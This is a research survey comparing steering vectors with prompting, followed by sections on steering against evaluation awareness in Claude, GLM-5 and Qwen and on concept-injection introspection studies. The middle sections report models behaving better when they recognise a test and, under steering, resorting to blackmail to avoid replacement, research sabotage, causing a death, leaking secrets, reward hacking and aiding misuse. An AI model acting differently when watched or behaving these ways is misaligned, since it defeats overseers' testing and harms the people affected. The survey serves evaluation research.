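Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compared two training targets. The first is to make responses containing the concept more likely. The second, reference-free preference steering (RePS), is to make such a response more likely than an ordinary response to the same instruction. For each pair, with the vector added, they calculate

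Δ = β × L(concept response) − L(ordinary response)

where L is the average log-probability per token. Training raises Δ. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the concept response unlikely. A matching term trains the vector for suppression by removing its direction from the activations and rewarding the ordinary response.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
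|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Trained for likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

The last two columns show results for Gemma 3 models, using 100 concepts and longer outputs. RePS beat prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model. In Gemma-2-9B, it closed 76% of the gap between difference in means and prompting at layer 20, and 51% at layer 31. On the Gemma 3 models, it reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score. Likelihood training alone accounts for most of the gain over difference in means.

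The team tried 72 combinations of settings for each trained method on the Gemma 2 models but copied the difference-in-means scores from AxBench, so unequal tuning may explain part of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte made a closer comparison, using single-layer vectors to give models evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas and comparing trait scores at the same coherence rating (80 out of 100). Likelihood training raised the score from 46 to 65 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and from 50 to 88 in an 8-billion-parameter one, but lowered it from 75 to 71 in a Qwen model. At the coherence that prompting achieved, training helped in all three models.

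The computer scientist John Hewitt claims more generally, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. The paper cites Wu, Yu and colleagues and Hewitt's own note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. In the terms of that title, adding a vector to the activations is a form of intervention, while averaging and gradient descent are ways of estimating which vector to add. The persona results suggest that averaging is often a poor estimator, though the Qwen exception makes a universal ranking premature. Hewitt also trained a single vector that performs a different task at each of four strengths, so better steering doesn't show that a trained vector is the model's own representation of a concept.

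### Training steering to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte started from what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries, and close to zero at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

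h ← h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

Here z is the steering vector, and the method learns z, w and b during training. If h · w + b is 1.5 at one token and −2 at the next, the method adds 1.5αz at the first and nothing at the second. They trained some versions to make the prompted response likely and others to match the prompted model's activations. They also compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer. The table gives the AxBench scores for these versions, with layer 20 as the single layer.

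| Training target | Layers | 2B, constant strength | 2B, varying strength | 9B, constant strength | 9B, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | One | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Likelihood | All | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| Activations | One | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| Activations | All | 0.783 | 0.871 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

The best version beat prompting on both the smaller model (0.871 against 0.731) and the larger one (1.120 against 1.075). HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a second network generates the intervention for each request, had already reached 1.091 on the larger model. But varying the strength from token to token, the paper's main idea, made little difference on that model with a single layer and added 0.067 with all layers. The training target and the number of layers mattered more. Matching activations hurt single-layer steering in the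 smaller model, so these results don't show that any one ingredient always helps.

The win also came with lower ratings for following the instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, the judge gave the best version an average concept rating of 1.202, against 1.055 for prompting, but a lower instruction rating (1.743 against 1.858). On Gemma-2-2B, the gap in instruction ratings was larger (1.427 against 1.760). The harmonic mean favors this trade because the concept rating is usually the lowest of the three. A user who cares more about getting the question answered might still choose prompting.

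On the personas, the same version beat prompting by about one point in the two Llama models and by 12 in Qwen, at equal coherence. It lost to prompting in all four models on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies obey format instructions such as avoiding commas. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.3% of the instructions with this version and 85.7% with prompting, partly because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for one fixed attribute can't convey. Adding steering to the prompt usually improved accuracy over prompting alone, just as it strengthened control in the steered summaries.

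### A gain that disappeared on a newer Gemini

All these comparisons use fairly small open models. Alex Turner, lead author of the wedding experiment, and Mark Kurzeja tested steering on Google's Gemini 1.5 in *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025). BiDPO is their name for a training method that Cao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). It trains one vector to favour a target answer when added and the opposite answer when subtracted.

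On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4, from 74.6% to 78.8%. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, steering raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the 256-example prompt reached 95%. Steering helped as much as before, but prompting caught up because the newer model learned much more from examples. The gap between 92.6% and 95% is only about six questions on a 256-question test, so it is stronger evidence that steering had lost its lead than that prompting was better.

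Steered free-text answers won 56.6% of comparisons on the older version but were slightly worse than unsteered ones on the newer version. An apparent improvement on a second test, HaluEval, came from reversed answer labels. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project. They had also come to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, so even the large accuracy gains may not reflect greater truthfulness.

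Better instruction-following can also make a prompt easier to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models to avoid certain behaviours, then used the user's message to argue against obeying it. On the judge's 0-to-2 scale, the prompt's suppression score fell from 0.561 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.427 and 0.275 in the 12- and 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 models. Steering with a RePS vector scored 0.870 and 0.734 in the two Gemma 3 models. In a separate test without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering in every model. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that steering could also control a deceptive model that ignores a request to be honest. That is a reason to study steering even where prompting scores higher, but neither AxBench nor the Gemini experiments tested this possibility.

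### Failed method or weak implementation?

In the last row of the AxBench results, a vector trained directly to raise the probability of concept responses scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained an additive vector for essentially the same target, at the same layer of the same model, and got 0.788. They varied the strength during training, which they say made training much more stable, and searched more carefully for good settings. The first score was evidence against only one implementation, though a reader could easily have concluded that training steering vectors doesn't work at all.

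How SAEs compare with prompting is still an open question, because the filters change which concepts are included in the comparison. A fairer test would keep every AxBench concept, search all the SAE's features for the one that best produces each concept, and score prompting on the same concepts. If SAEs still did worse after a thorough search, poor feature descriptions would no longer be a good explanation.

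A fair comparison also requires that methods have access to the same information. In AxBench, the trained vectors learned from 72 responses per concept, generated by GPT-4o mini, which writes better than the small Gemma models, while SAE steering used only a description. Some of the trained vectors' advantage may come from those examples. The Gemini comparison was fairer in this respect because the vector and the prompt used the same 256 questions.

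Steering and prompting should also get equal tuning. AxBench chose the best of 14 strengths for each steering vector but gave prompting no comparable search. This imbalance favoured steering, which makes prompting's large win more convincing, but it also weakens Heyman and Vandeputte's narrow win for steering on Gemma-2-9B. To match the strength search, researchers could have a language model write 14 prompts for each concept, choose the best one on the five instructions used to choose the strength, and score it on the other five.

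## Steering against evaluation awareness: the UK AI Security Institute's replication

The AxBench comparisons treated steering as a way to control a model, but developers also use it in testing. Before releasing a model, they put it in staged situations where it could misbehave. A model that recognises the staging may behave better there than in real use. Anthropic has therefore steered against its models' internal signs of recognition and checked whether their behaviour got worse. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried the method on another company's model. Vectors made from irrelevant sentences changed that model's behaviour about as much as the vectors intended to target recognition.

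### Why testers suppress evaluation awareness

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises an evaluation and behaves differently as a result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an example from METR, which tests AI models. METR planted fake labels in some of its tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or listed refusal as the desired behaviour, but its final output rarely mentioned the label's influence.

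Testers can count verbalised awareness, where the model writes that the situation looks like a test, but they can't count unverbalised awareness this way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on staged workplace scenarios and found almost no verbalised awareness in most of them. It also reports that deleting instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models, so steering isn't the only way to lower it.

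To steer against awareness, testers find a vector that represents "this is a test" and subtract it from the model's activations. If the model then misbehaves more, awareness of the test may have been restraining it, provided the steering didn't encourage misbehaviour in some other way. If its behaviour stays the same, its good conduct probably doesn't depend on awareness, as long as the steering lowered awareness enough to matter. Control directions help testers check the first condition but not the second.

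*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness, and the size and direction of the behaviour change depended on the model and the task. A vector can also track the test without affecting what the model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction that separated evaluation from deployment wording with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the title indicates, the direction did not detect deliberate underperformance.

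### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten random features

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the test report published with that model, describes 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single contrast pair, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, in three sets of staged scenarios.

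| Scenarios | Verbalised awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots (chances to misbehave unseen) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0 | At most a few prompts | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

All 14 vectors reduced verbalised awareness in the honeypots, though many increased misaligned actions only slightly or not at all. An earlier training snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly and in some cases became more misaligned than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for part of the model's good behaviour, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

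As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced verbalised awareness less and produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots. This is good evidence that steering with an arbitrary SAE feature of that length is not enough to produce an 8% rate. It is weaker evidence about the four contrast-pair vectors, because no control matched their lengths. Anthropic left these vectors at their natural lengths, which differed, and multiplied them all by the same coefficient. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths by hand to make effects as visible as possible without garbling the text. If it tuned them on the intended vectors, the comparison somewhat favoured those vectors.

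Two of Anthropic's own caveats matter more. The first is that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. With one contrast-pair vector subtracted, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. The second is that a vector could combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it removes some of both. Anthropic thinks this less likely because neither the contrast pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. Comparison with random features can't rule it out, since a vector that was half about ethics would easily have a larger effect than they do.

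A separate weakness is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling the honeypots, as it later disclosed when it released Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn to pass a familiar kind of test without behaving better elsewhere, and subtracting an awareness vector may not undo that training. The low rates under steering are therefore less reassuring than they would be on unfamiliar scenarios.

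### Claude Opus 4.6 and steering at every layer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more uniform procedure. The team used four vectors, all from contrasting prompts, and subtracted them at every layer. It scaled each vector by the same factor at all layers, chosen so that strength 1 corresponded to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. It used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled output negligible.

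That number understates the total shift. Suppose the raw vectors at an early, a middle and a late layer have lengths 2, 4 and 8, and the average middle-layer activation has length 100. Multiplying by 25 brings the middle vector to 100 and the others to 50 and 200. At strength 0.1, the software subtracts vectors of length 5, 10 and 20. The layers share one running sum, so if the three vectors point the same way, they shift it by 35. A control with raw lengths of 4, 4 and 4 would shift it by 30. Matching a steering vector and a control at the middle layer therefore doesn't guarantee that their total shifts are equal.

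In conversations with an automated auditor, subtracting one vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This vector contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation. The steered model scored worse than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. The controls and the other three intended vectors had much smaller effects. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may assist misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting.

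Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero under every vector. To check whether steering had removed evaluation awareness in the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle's descriptions mentioned evaluation much less often after steering, but still fairly often. Opus 4.6 therefore probably still recognised the test in many runs, so the near-zero blackmail rate doesn't establish how it would act if it suspected nothing.

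Anthropic called its controls for Opus 4.6 random vectors, but it derived them from contrast pairs unrelated to evaluation awareness, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. AISI used the same kind of control. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had used random SAE features instead.

### A model with a known deployment behaviour

Experiments on Claude can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows how the model would act if it were sure it wasn't being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Tim Hua and colleagues built a model for which they did know this. They trained it on documents describing it as a model that writes type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. From the documents, the model also learned that a particular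 cue always means a test. The researchers then trained it further by rewarding type hints in evaluation settings.

The finished model used type hints more often when a prompt suggested an evaluation. Steering made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained that cue. The team computed the vector from the model before this training, when it had not yet learned to link tests with type hints, so the vector could not contain that link. This addresses the concern about combined concepts better than any random control could.

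The success shows that steering can recover a hidden deployment behaviour in at least one case. But the behaviour was a harmless habit that the researchers had deliberately tied to evaluation, and steering may have a less clear effect on a model that avoids blackmail for several reasons. Anthropic used prompts from this work for two of its four Opus 4.6 vectors, and the AISI team also used these prompts.

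### The GLM-5 replication

Outsiders can't steer Claude because they have no access to its activations. AISI's Model Transparency Team therefore used GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights released in February 2026. The team tested it in the blackmail scenario, in which a model working as a company's email agent can use compromising information to avoid being replaced. As in the Opus 4.6 experiments, the team steered at all layers. It also monitored the model's scores on mathematics and on calling software tools to check that steering hadn't badly impaired its abilities.

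The team compared Anthropic's contrast pairs with several unrelated ones. One control used the difference, in either direction, between "She placed the book on the top shelf" and the same sentence with "bottom". *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of the team's post, describes this vector's effect on blackmail as comparable to that of the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The summary gives no rates, so it supports only a claim about the effect's rough size and direction.

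In GLM-5, steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and to frequent statements that the scenario was a test. A vector about shelves therefore had the effects that testers would expect from an evaluation-awareness vector, in both directions.

According to Smith, effects also did not always grow with steering strength. One vector could lower verbalised awareness and also lower misbehaviour in the runs where the model did not mention a test. If awareness were the only thing restraining the model, lowering it should have increased misbehaviour in those runs. The team also tried two vectors about the purpose of the test (for instance, whether it measures safety or capability) rather than its existence. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well as suppressing awareness.

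The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. That seems right. The study tests a new model, so it can't show that Anthropic's measurements on Claude were wrong. But it shows that, in at least one capable model, a large effect in the expected direction is poor evidence that the vector acted through evaluation awareness. Smith suggests that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as controls because they aren't neutral. But dropping these controls would hide a problem they are meant to reveal, since a change in behaviour under a control vector is evidence that the intended vector's effect may not be specific.

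### Random directions and unrelated concepts

A Gaussian random vector, whose numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve, is equally likely to point in any direction. An unrelated-concept vector points in a direction the model uses to represent a difference in meaning. The two can have very different effects even when they are the same length.

The earlier approximation g · v (sensitivity times push) shows why. With d numbers per activation, a Gaussian vector typically changes an input's score by

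‖g‖ ‖v‖ / √d

which for 4,096 numbers is 1/64 of the largest change that a vector of that length could cause. Now suppose that both g and the differences between ordinary sentences lie mostly within 100 dimensions. A random direction within those 100 typically produces 1/10 of the maximum, over six times as much. Real activations are less tidy, but a book-shelf vector could easily have a sizeable effect where Gaussian noise has almost none.

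If Gaussian vectors of the same length as the intended vector don't change the behaviour, the tester can rule out that any disturbance of that size would have changed it. Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs and random SAE features also test whether any meaningful direction would have changed the behaviour. Sentence pairs also have an advantage over SAE features when the intended vector comes from sentences, because both vectors then share any artefacts of the method used to build them. None of these controls can rule out a second concept inside the intended vector. To do that, the tester has to decompose the vector or, as Hua and colleagues did, build it before the model learns the behaviour.

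A single unrelated pair is also a noisy control, because its accidental differences aren't averaged out as they would be in CAA. In the pair about shelves, "top" and "bottom" might carry associations with status or quality that matter in a workplace drama. Testing many similar pairs with different nouns and verbs would show whether the GLM-5 result is specific to this pair or applies to sentence pairs in general.

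The type of control explains some of the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, but not the result for Opus 4.6, where unrelated sentence pairs also had little effect. How often each model misbehaves without steering may matter more. If steering raises the log-odds of misbehaving by 2, a model that misbehaves in 50% of runs goes to 88%, while one that misbehaves in 0.1% goes to 0.7%, which a test of 100 prompts would usually record as zero or one case. Claude's near-zero rates could therefore hide the same nonspecific effect that is obvious in a model with a higher baseline. Reporting how much each control changes the log-probability of the misaligned action would test this, because that measure can change even when the action never occurs.

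Hua and colleagues' model offers a cleaner test of the shelf vector. If subtracting the vector also removed the type hints in evaluation settings, without making the code worse, the GLM-5 result would seem to reflect a general weakness of the method. If only the intended vectors worked, the blackmail scenario would become a more likely explanation for that result.

### Steering towards automated grading

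A later study and its rerun add evidence for that suspicion. In September 2026, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* described a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, built from 270 contrast pairs. In each pair, one text stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a human would evaluate it. The team added the vector at every token in layer 36.

Steering towards the script made the model more likely to cause a man's death in one staged scenario and to leak company secrets in another. The model also gave more TruthfulQA answers that it had identified as false in its own reasoning, apparently because common misconceptions are often the expected answer in trivia tests. Steering towards the human usually had the opposite effects, but it increased sycophancy, and steering towards the script slightly reduced blackmail.

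The team had not tested control vectors. Readers asked for them in the comments, and one suggested "top shelf" and "bottom shelf". Another commenter then reran several of the tests with independent code and pointed out that the contrast pairs varied both the evaluator and the criterion, since the script checked whether an answer was correct and the human judged its overall quality. The rerun separated these with four kinds of statement: machine and correctness (MC), machine and quality (MQ), human and correctness (HC), and human and quality (HQ).

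evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The two components add up to MC − HQ, which corresponds to the original vector. Their cosine similarities with the original were 0.66 and 0.76, so it contained a good deal of both. A vector contrasting ruthless with ethical conduct had a similarity of only 0.02 with the original, which makes a hidden "misbehave" component unlikely. Before steering, the commenter removed from each component the part it shared with the other, and added a Gaussian vector of the same length as the original vector.

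The table shows how much each result rose or fell when the commenter added the vector instead of subtracting it. Murder, leaking and TruthfulQA accuracy are in percentage points. A positive reward-hacking figure means adding the vector made the model cater more to the grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

| Vector and strength | Murder | Leaking | Reward hacking | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
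| Original, 0.1 | +34 | +16 | +10 | −4.7 |
| Evaluator only, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +11 | −3.2 |
| Criterion only, 0.1 | +22 | +42 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Gaussian, 0.1 | +6 | −16 | −1 | +1.0 |
| Original, 0.3 | +70 | +58 | +27 | −8.5 |
| Evaluator only, 0.3 | +42 | +8 | +22 | −4.4 |
| Criterion only, 0.3 | +70 | +54 | +5 | −3.8 |
| Gaussian, 0.3 | −18 | −46 | −3 | +0.4 |

The reward-hacking and TruthfulQA results are well supported. The original vector changed both as the study had reported, and the Gaussian vector barely changed either, even at the higher strength. The staged-scenario results are less well supported. At strength 0.3, reversing the sign of the Gaussian vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. By the formula above, a Gaussian vector should have the weakest effect of any control, so the leaking rate in this model is evidently sensitive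 to many kinds of disturbance.

The commenter regards the staged scenarios as reliable at strength 0.1. This is reasonable for murder, where the original vector produced a gap of 34 points and the Gaussian noise vector a gap of 6, but not for leaking, where both produced gaps of 16 points in opposite directions. All the murder and leaking rates in the rerun are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per setting, and with so few runs a 16-point gap could be largely chance. With only one Gaussian vector, we can't tell how large a gap noise usually causes.

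The split also changes how the study's results can be interpreted. At strength 0.1, the evaluator component had no effect on murder or leaking, while the criterion component affected both. Those two effects therefore seem to come from being marked right or wrong, whoever does the marking. Reward hacking followed the evaluator component instead. A random control could not have revealed this difference, because the original vector had a larger effect than noise on both murder and reward hacking.

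The rerun partly reproduced the study's personality results. At strength 0.3, the original vector lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62 and raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, while the Gaussian vector moved every listed trait by 5 points or less. Machiavellianism, which the study had reported as rising, stayed at 34 in the rerun, although it rose to 44 with the evaluator component alone.

In reply to a comment, the original team described another vector, made by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering towards the human again reduced misconduct in the staged scenarios, but steering away from the human did not increase it. The harm therefore seems to require steering towards automated grading, not just away from human review. Since noise also affects behaviour in those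 scenarios, this comparison needs Gaussian controls at the same strengths before it can count as strong evidence.

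## Injected concepts and model introspection: a year of replications

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked steered models whether they noticed the steering, whereas the experiments described so far measured what steered models do. In about 20% of trials with an added concept vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an "injected thought" and named the concept. It never reported one in trials without a vector. Other teams have since found that open models also report injections, but the teams disagree about whether these reports are introspection, meaning that a model examines its own internal states. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment.

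### Asking Claude about an injected thought

In concept injection, researchers steer a model's activations and ask the model about the steering. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) started from 50 randomly chosen words, including "bread", "oceans" and "secrecy". To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words.

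Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about, adding the vector starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the reply. An LLM judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one such reply, the model denied an injection, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

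Opus 4.1 did best with the vector added about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4. At low strengths it usually missed the injection, and at high strengths its text became incoherent. The success rate of about 20% comes from the best setting, so selecting that setting may have inflated the rate slightly. But Lindsey then tested new lists of words at the same layer and at strength 2, and the model succeeded on some words in every category, most often on abstract nouns such as "justice".

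None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusals, often reported injections that had not happened. Models not trained as assistants did no better than chance.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also have represented the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that the yes-or-no question provides only indirect evidence about this last requirement. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

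Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. One is that the model claims to detect a thought because that gives it an excuse to talk about an injected concept such as bread. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%, though with 50 trials the true rate could be from about 10% to 31%. Another is that the vector makes the model answer "yes" more often to any question, but the same vectors didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no".

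Random vectors worked less well. The model reported none of them until their norm matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Negated concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, but the words the model named for negated and random vectors followed no pattern. So even Claude can report an injection without identifying its content.

### Injection reports in open models

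Three studies give the fullest tests on models with downloadable weights. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the procedure so that steering ended before the question began. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, stayed close to the original procedure and looked for the components responsible. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, extended the test to 821 concepts, building on Neev Parikh's open-source version of the experiment.

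| Study | Model | Layer | Strength | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds through | 2 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21–42 of 64 | 20 | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 30 | 3.5–6 | 53.9% | At most 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
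| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 | 7–10 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because the strengths multiply vectors of different lengths and the rates have different denominators. Lederman and Mahowald leave garbled and off-topic replies out of their percentages, but Lindsey counts them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald's figures are also averages over several strengths at the best layer. At layer 80, Qwen3-235B reported an injection only 3.6% of the time.

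Macar and colleagues chose Gemma3-27B because it did best among models of similar size. It did better at strength 4, their usual setting, where it reported about 37% of injections overall. The rate was 66.1% for the 242 concepts it detected most readily and 8.8% for the other 258.

The false-alarm samples are also small. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even that rate would not account for 53.9%, so adding the vectors changed what these models reported.

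### How the question changes the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the model while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the intermediate results the model had stored for the earlier tokens. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token was "yes", averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

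When the prompt said only that researchers inject concepts into activations, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how information passes from earlier tokens to later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%.

Besides making "yes" more likely in general, the document increased the injection's effect on the answer from about 0.4 to about 4.4 in log-odds. The signal also seems to exist inside the model when the output doesn't show it. In logit lens readings, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

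The abstract of *Latent Introspection* on the ICML 2026 conference site credits the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The paper's full set of 24 prompts makes that doubtful. It combines four descriptions of the intervention with six background texts, including one about gardening, and scores each combination by

balanced accuracy = (rate of "yes" with injection + rate of "no" without) / 2

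Guessing scores 50%. With the document, the correct description reached 70%, but a false one saying the researchers had fine-tuned the weights reached 84%. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, so accurate information can't explain that increase.

The effect also reversed in Llama-3.3-70B, where the same document lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A score below 50% means the model answers "yes" more often without an injection than with one, in this case by about 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, reached 88.6% with the correct description and the document.

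Macar and colleagues found more stable results across their seven prompts, which they tested at strength 4 on Gemma3-27B (layer 37) and Qwen3-235B (layer 75). Detection was moderate, with no false alarms, under the original wording, an invitation to discuss another concept, and a warning that injections were rare. The same was true when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept, which is further evidence that a tendency to mention the concept doesn't explain the detections.

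Other changes had larger effects. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Asking whether the model noticed "anything unusual", without mentioning injections, lowered detection and raised false alarms in both models. Hinting that an injection might feel like a word on the tip of the tongue had the same effects.

Injections also raised Opus 4.1's "yes" answers from 20% to 42% when Lindsey asked, without further explanation, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. However, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

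Part of the sensitivity probably comes from how developers train models to talk about themselves. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma's activations, on the theory that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses its reports of injected concepts. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's usual detection rate may therefore depend as much on its willingness to say "yes" as on what it can detect.

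### Reporting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald found no resemblance between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concepts. The guesses should show some resemblance if the models report injections because they have recognised the concept. Of the 4,733 replies in which Qwen3-235B reported an injection and named a specific wrong concept, 74.8% named "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the vector represented.

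Their next experiments separated reporting an injection from naming the injected concept. First, they replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the instructions with the injected word. If a model had used this odd reply as evidence of an injection, it should have reported injections in trials without a vector, but it never did. With a vector, the inserted word raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.

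They then stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the right concept much less often. So the model apparently doesn't need steering during its reply to report an injection, but naming the concept correctly at those layers relies heavily on the vector pushing the model towards the word as it writes.

The model may start from a default guess such as "apple" and name the right concept only if continued steering overcomes the default. The timing fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words with injection at layer 35.

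*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar result from a different test. It injected the vector for one word, such as "oceans", into 14 open models and asked them either about that word or about an unrelated one, such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept should be more likely to say "yes" to the matching word. None of the 14 showed a statistically significant difference.

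Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their model could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured success as mutual information, the number of bits the answer gives about which concept they injected. Guessing gives 0 bits, and perfect answers give log₂ 9, or 3.17. The model reached 1.05 bits with the correct description and the document on introspection, and 1.66 bits with the best of the 24 prompts. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

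Lederman and Mahowald accept that these results show information about the concept surviving after steering ends, but they object that the model need not recognise that information. A programming vector that left traces in the earlier tokens could make the "programming" option more likely without the model representing that anyone had injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have stronger evidence from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where prompts that improved detection also improved identification (a correlation of 0.68), as would be expected if both relied on one ability. But they found no significant correlation in the two larger models.

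### A weakened "no"

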